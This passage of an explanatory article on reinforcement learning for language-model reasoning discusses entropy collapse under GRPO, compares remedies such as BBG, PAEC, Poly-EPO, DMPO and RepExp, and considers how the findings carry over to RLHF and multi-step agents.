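Lack of benefit doesn't by itself explain a loss, and for that one has to look at the policy's entropy. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, restate a relation that Cui and colleagues derived in 2025. For a simple policy that chooses among fixed options $a$, one update changes the entropy by approximately

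$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\;\pi(a)A(a)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $A$ is the advantage, and the covariance is over options drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the options that gain are the ones the policy already prefers.

Take a maths problem with three possible solutions, two right and one wrong. The policy is right 70% of the time, so a right solution has an advantage of 0.3 and a wrong one −0.7. This is the result of one average update with a step size of 1:

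| Solution | Before | Advantage | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and right | 60% | +0.3 | 67.5% |
| Rare and right | 10% | +0.3 | 9.7% |
| Wrong | 30% | −0.7 | 22.8% |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, and entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.83. The rare solution loses probability even though the program always marks it right. The policy writes the common solution six times as often, so training reinforces it six times as strongly, and the probabilities must sum to one. Under the exact RLHF solution, two answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. Chen and colleagues, like many others, leave the KL penalty out of RLVR. Without it, each update widens the gap between the two correct solutions as long as some answers are still wrong.

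The relation also predicts when entropy will rise. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, rewarding a success moves probability towards an unlikely answer. This spreads probability more evenly across answers, so entropy increases at first. It falls when repeated rewards reinforce a solution the policy already favours. A real network complicates this, because changing one answer's probability also changes the probabilities of similar answers.

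*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy fell faster on prompts from the subjects used in training than on other prompts, and that the confidence of models whose entropy fell more sharply was less trustworthy. In 2026, Ba and colleagues trained three models with up to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the GRPO model scored below its own starting model at both $k=16$ and $k=32$.

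One study compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which add random noise to a model's weights, test the altered copies, and move the weights towards those that did well. With 32 noise directions and about the same compute as GRPO, evolution strategies raised average pass@16 and pass@32 above the starting models' scores. GRPO raised pass@1 more. For one model on GPQA, a set of science questions, entropy dropped substantially under GRPO and stayed largely stable under evolution strategies. The two methods differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that low entropy caused the lower pass@k.

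### Remedies and what they reward

The overtraining study suggests a remedy that does not change the reward. Its method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), weights each problem by how much further training could raise pass@k. With eight answers per problem, problems with no correct answer get 67% of the weight, those with one get 23%, and those with four or more get none. On OlympiadBench, BBG raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and kept pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, while pass@256 fell to 68.7% under REINFORCE, an ordinary policy-gradient method. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, BBG raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. Each method was run only once.

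Entropy control adjusts the policy's randomness directly. Cui and colleagues' Clip-Cov and KL-Cov methods restrain updates on the tokens with the highest covariance in the formula above. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to the advantage. It found that tokens that connect or redirect an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, so extra randomness may be more useful there than elsewhere.

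*PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies that idea token by token. One part of its score compares the two most likely next tokens, and equals 1 if they are tied and 0.2 if one is nine times as likely as the other. High-scoring tokens get most of an entropy bonus, and a penalty applies if their average entropy drops below a set fraction of its initial level. The penalty keeps the policy from becoming completely certain at points where a solution could branch, without adding randomness to every token.

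A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PAEC averaged 41.6% on five maths benchmarks under majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers as final. GRPO scored 35.5%, and PAEC beat both Clip-Cov and KL-Cov by 3.8 points. The gain over GRPO was smaller for the average accuracy of single answers, at 32.7% against 30.3%. Three of the benchmarks come from AIME, where one problem can move the score by more than 3 points. A higher majority-vote score also doesn't establish that the model can solve more problems, because the score can rise when more of its answers agree on the right one.

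*Poly-EPO* rewards sets of answers. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, have a second language model group the answers to a prompt by reasoning strategy. A set of $n$ answers then scores

$$f=\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r(x,y_i)\right)\times\frac{\text{number of distinct strategies}}{n},$$

and each answer's advantage is the average, over the sets that contain it, of the set's score minus the mean score. Suppose the policy writes four answers. Three are right and use the same strategy, and the fourth is wrong but uses a different one. Among sets of three, the one without the fourth answer scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, and each of the others scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.03 and each right one gets −0.01. Subtracting the mean in the ordinary way would have given the wrong answer −0.75. The method therefore lets the policy keep working on an approach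 that hasn't yet succeeded.

Orney and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 53,000 maths problems. The base model's pass@k overtook GRPO's from as early as $k=32$, and it also overtook that of a GRPO version that added a diversity bonus to each answer's reward. Poly-EPO improved more as $k$ grew, with gains in pass@k of up to 20%. Poly-EPO also increased the number of strategies among correct answers, while GRPO's number declined after about 200 steps. The pass@k results are better evidence than the strategy counts, because the model that counted the strategies had also supplied the training signal.

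Distribution matching changes the training target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* traces the narrowing to reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own answers and so does not penalise it for good answers it never generates. Forward KL divergence would penalise these omissions because it averages over the target distribution, but nobody can directly draw the samples needed to compute it. The paper's method, DMPO, uses the group of answers the policy has just generated as a substitute. It gives each answer a target share proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ and penalises the squared difference between that share and the policy's own. If the policy finds two equally good delivery routes but favours one, the penalty raises the probability of the other.

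*Beyond Mode Collapse* tested this on problems such as route planning, where many solutions are valid but few are close to the best. DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO. When the problems were presented as images, DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4%. The gain on mathematics was 2.0%. Because the target covers only answers in the group, DMPO can preserve variety among the answers the policy has sampled but can't add an answer the policy has missed.

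Tuyls and colleagues come closest to a classical novelty bonus. Their method, RepExp, turns each answer into a vector $h$ of 512 numbers, computed from the model's last-layer activity much as in DEPO. Each answer in a group of $k$ receives the reward

$$r(x,y_i)+\beta\,h_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^\top,$$

where $\beta$ here sets the size of the bonus. It is the square of the unfamiliarity measure in SpannerSampling. If seven of eight answers have the same vector of length one, the eighth has a perpendicular one, and $\lambda=1$, the seven get a bonus of $0.125\beta$ each and the eighth gets $0.5\beta$. Unlike the Atari bonuses, this one has no memory of earlier training steps, because $\Sigma$ includes only the current group.

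On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RepExp did as well in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. On the three benchmarks tested, the GRPO version did worse than the base model when both were given many attempts, but the RepExp version did not. Unlikeliness, a competing method, scored slightly higher than RepExp on AIME up to 64 attempts and lower after that.

These methods differ most on the problems where exploration matters most, those with no correct answer in the group. Their formulas imply the following.

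| Method | Effect when every sampled answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| GRPO | No update |
| BBG | Makes the sampled answers less likely |
| PAEC | Discourages certainty at the tokens it selects |
| Poly-EPO | No update, because every set scores zero |
| DMPO | Evens out the probabilities of the sampled answers |
| RepExp | Favours the most unusual of the sampled answers |

Poly-EPO may still help with such problems indirectly, if a strategy it preserved on one problem solves another. BBG, PAEC, DMPO and RepExp change what the policy tries next on the same problem, but none can direct the policy towards a correct answer before it has written one.

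### Applying the results to RLHF

The sampling limit and the entropy relation also apply to RLHF, because neither depends on where the rewards come from. But RLHF's KL penalty counteracts the effect, so the size of the effect in RLVR is a poor guide to its size in RLHF.

The diversity rewards are harder to transfer to RLHF because a learned reward model, unlike a program, is least reliable on unusual answers. If developers used RepExp or Poly-EPO with a frozen reward model, they could get a wider variety of answers that the model scores incorrectly.

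RepExp can also select which answers to check, a use that suits human feedback better. Tuyls and colleagues had models write a large pool of answers, picked a varied subset using the same novelty measure, and sent only that subset to the checker. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, this improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% over random sampling on four sets of maths and programming problems. It doesn't save computing, because the model still writes the whole pool, but Tuyls and colleagues expect it to be useful where an expensive expert judges each answer.

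Pass@256 has no equivalent for bear stories because no program recognises a good one. To find out whether a policy has lost good answers, a developer has to pay people to read hundreds of samples per prompt.

### Agents that act over many steps

In the experiments so far, the policy reads a problem, writes one solution and receives a grade. An agent that searches the web or edits code also changes what it sees next, just as a player does when opening a door in Montezuma's Revenge.

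Suppose an agent has to fix a bug by opening the right file, running the right test, reading the right log and changing the right function. If it makes each choice correctly 20% of the time, it succeeds once in 625 attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a success only 1.3% of the time. Varied reasoning in the last step won't help if the agent never opened the file that contains the bug.

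Some classical exploration methods become relevant again. A developer can copy a software environment halfway through a task and let the agent try different continuations from there, as Go-Explore did with saved games. A live website usually can't be rewound. Novelty bonuses also bring back the noisy-TV problem, because the web has endless unfamiliar text. An agent rewarded for every new page could earn the bonus by opening pages at random.

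Yue and colleagues name interaction over many turns as one way RLVR might get past the base model's limits. There is much less evidence on how agents explore during such training than on how models explore when they give single answers. Verma writes that a search agent's entropy collapsed at step 30 of training. This is a self-published account by one practitioner using one or a few GPUs, so it shows that an agent can narrow within a few dozen updates but not how often this happens. Token entropy is also an incomplete measure of an agent's exploration, because an agent can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still send the same search query every time. A better test would record which pages, files and tools the agent reaches.
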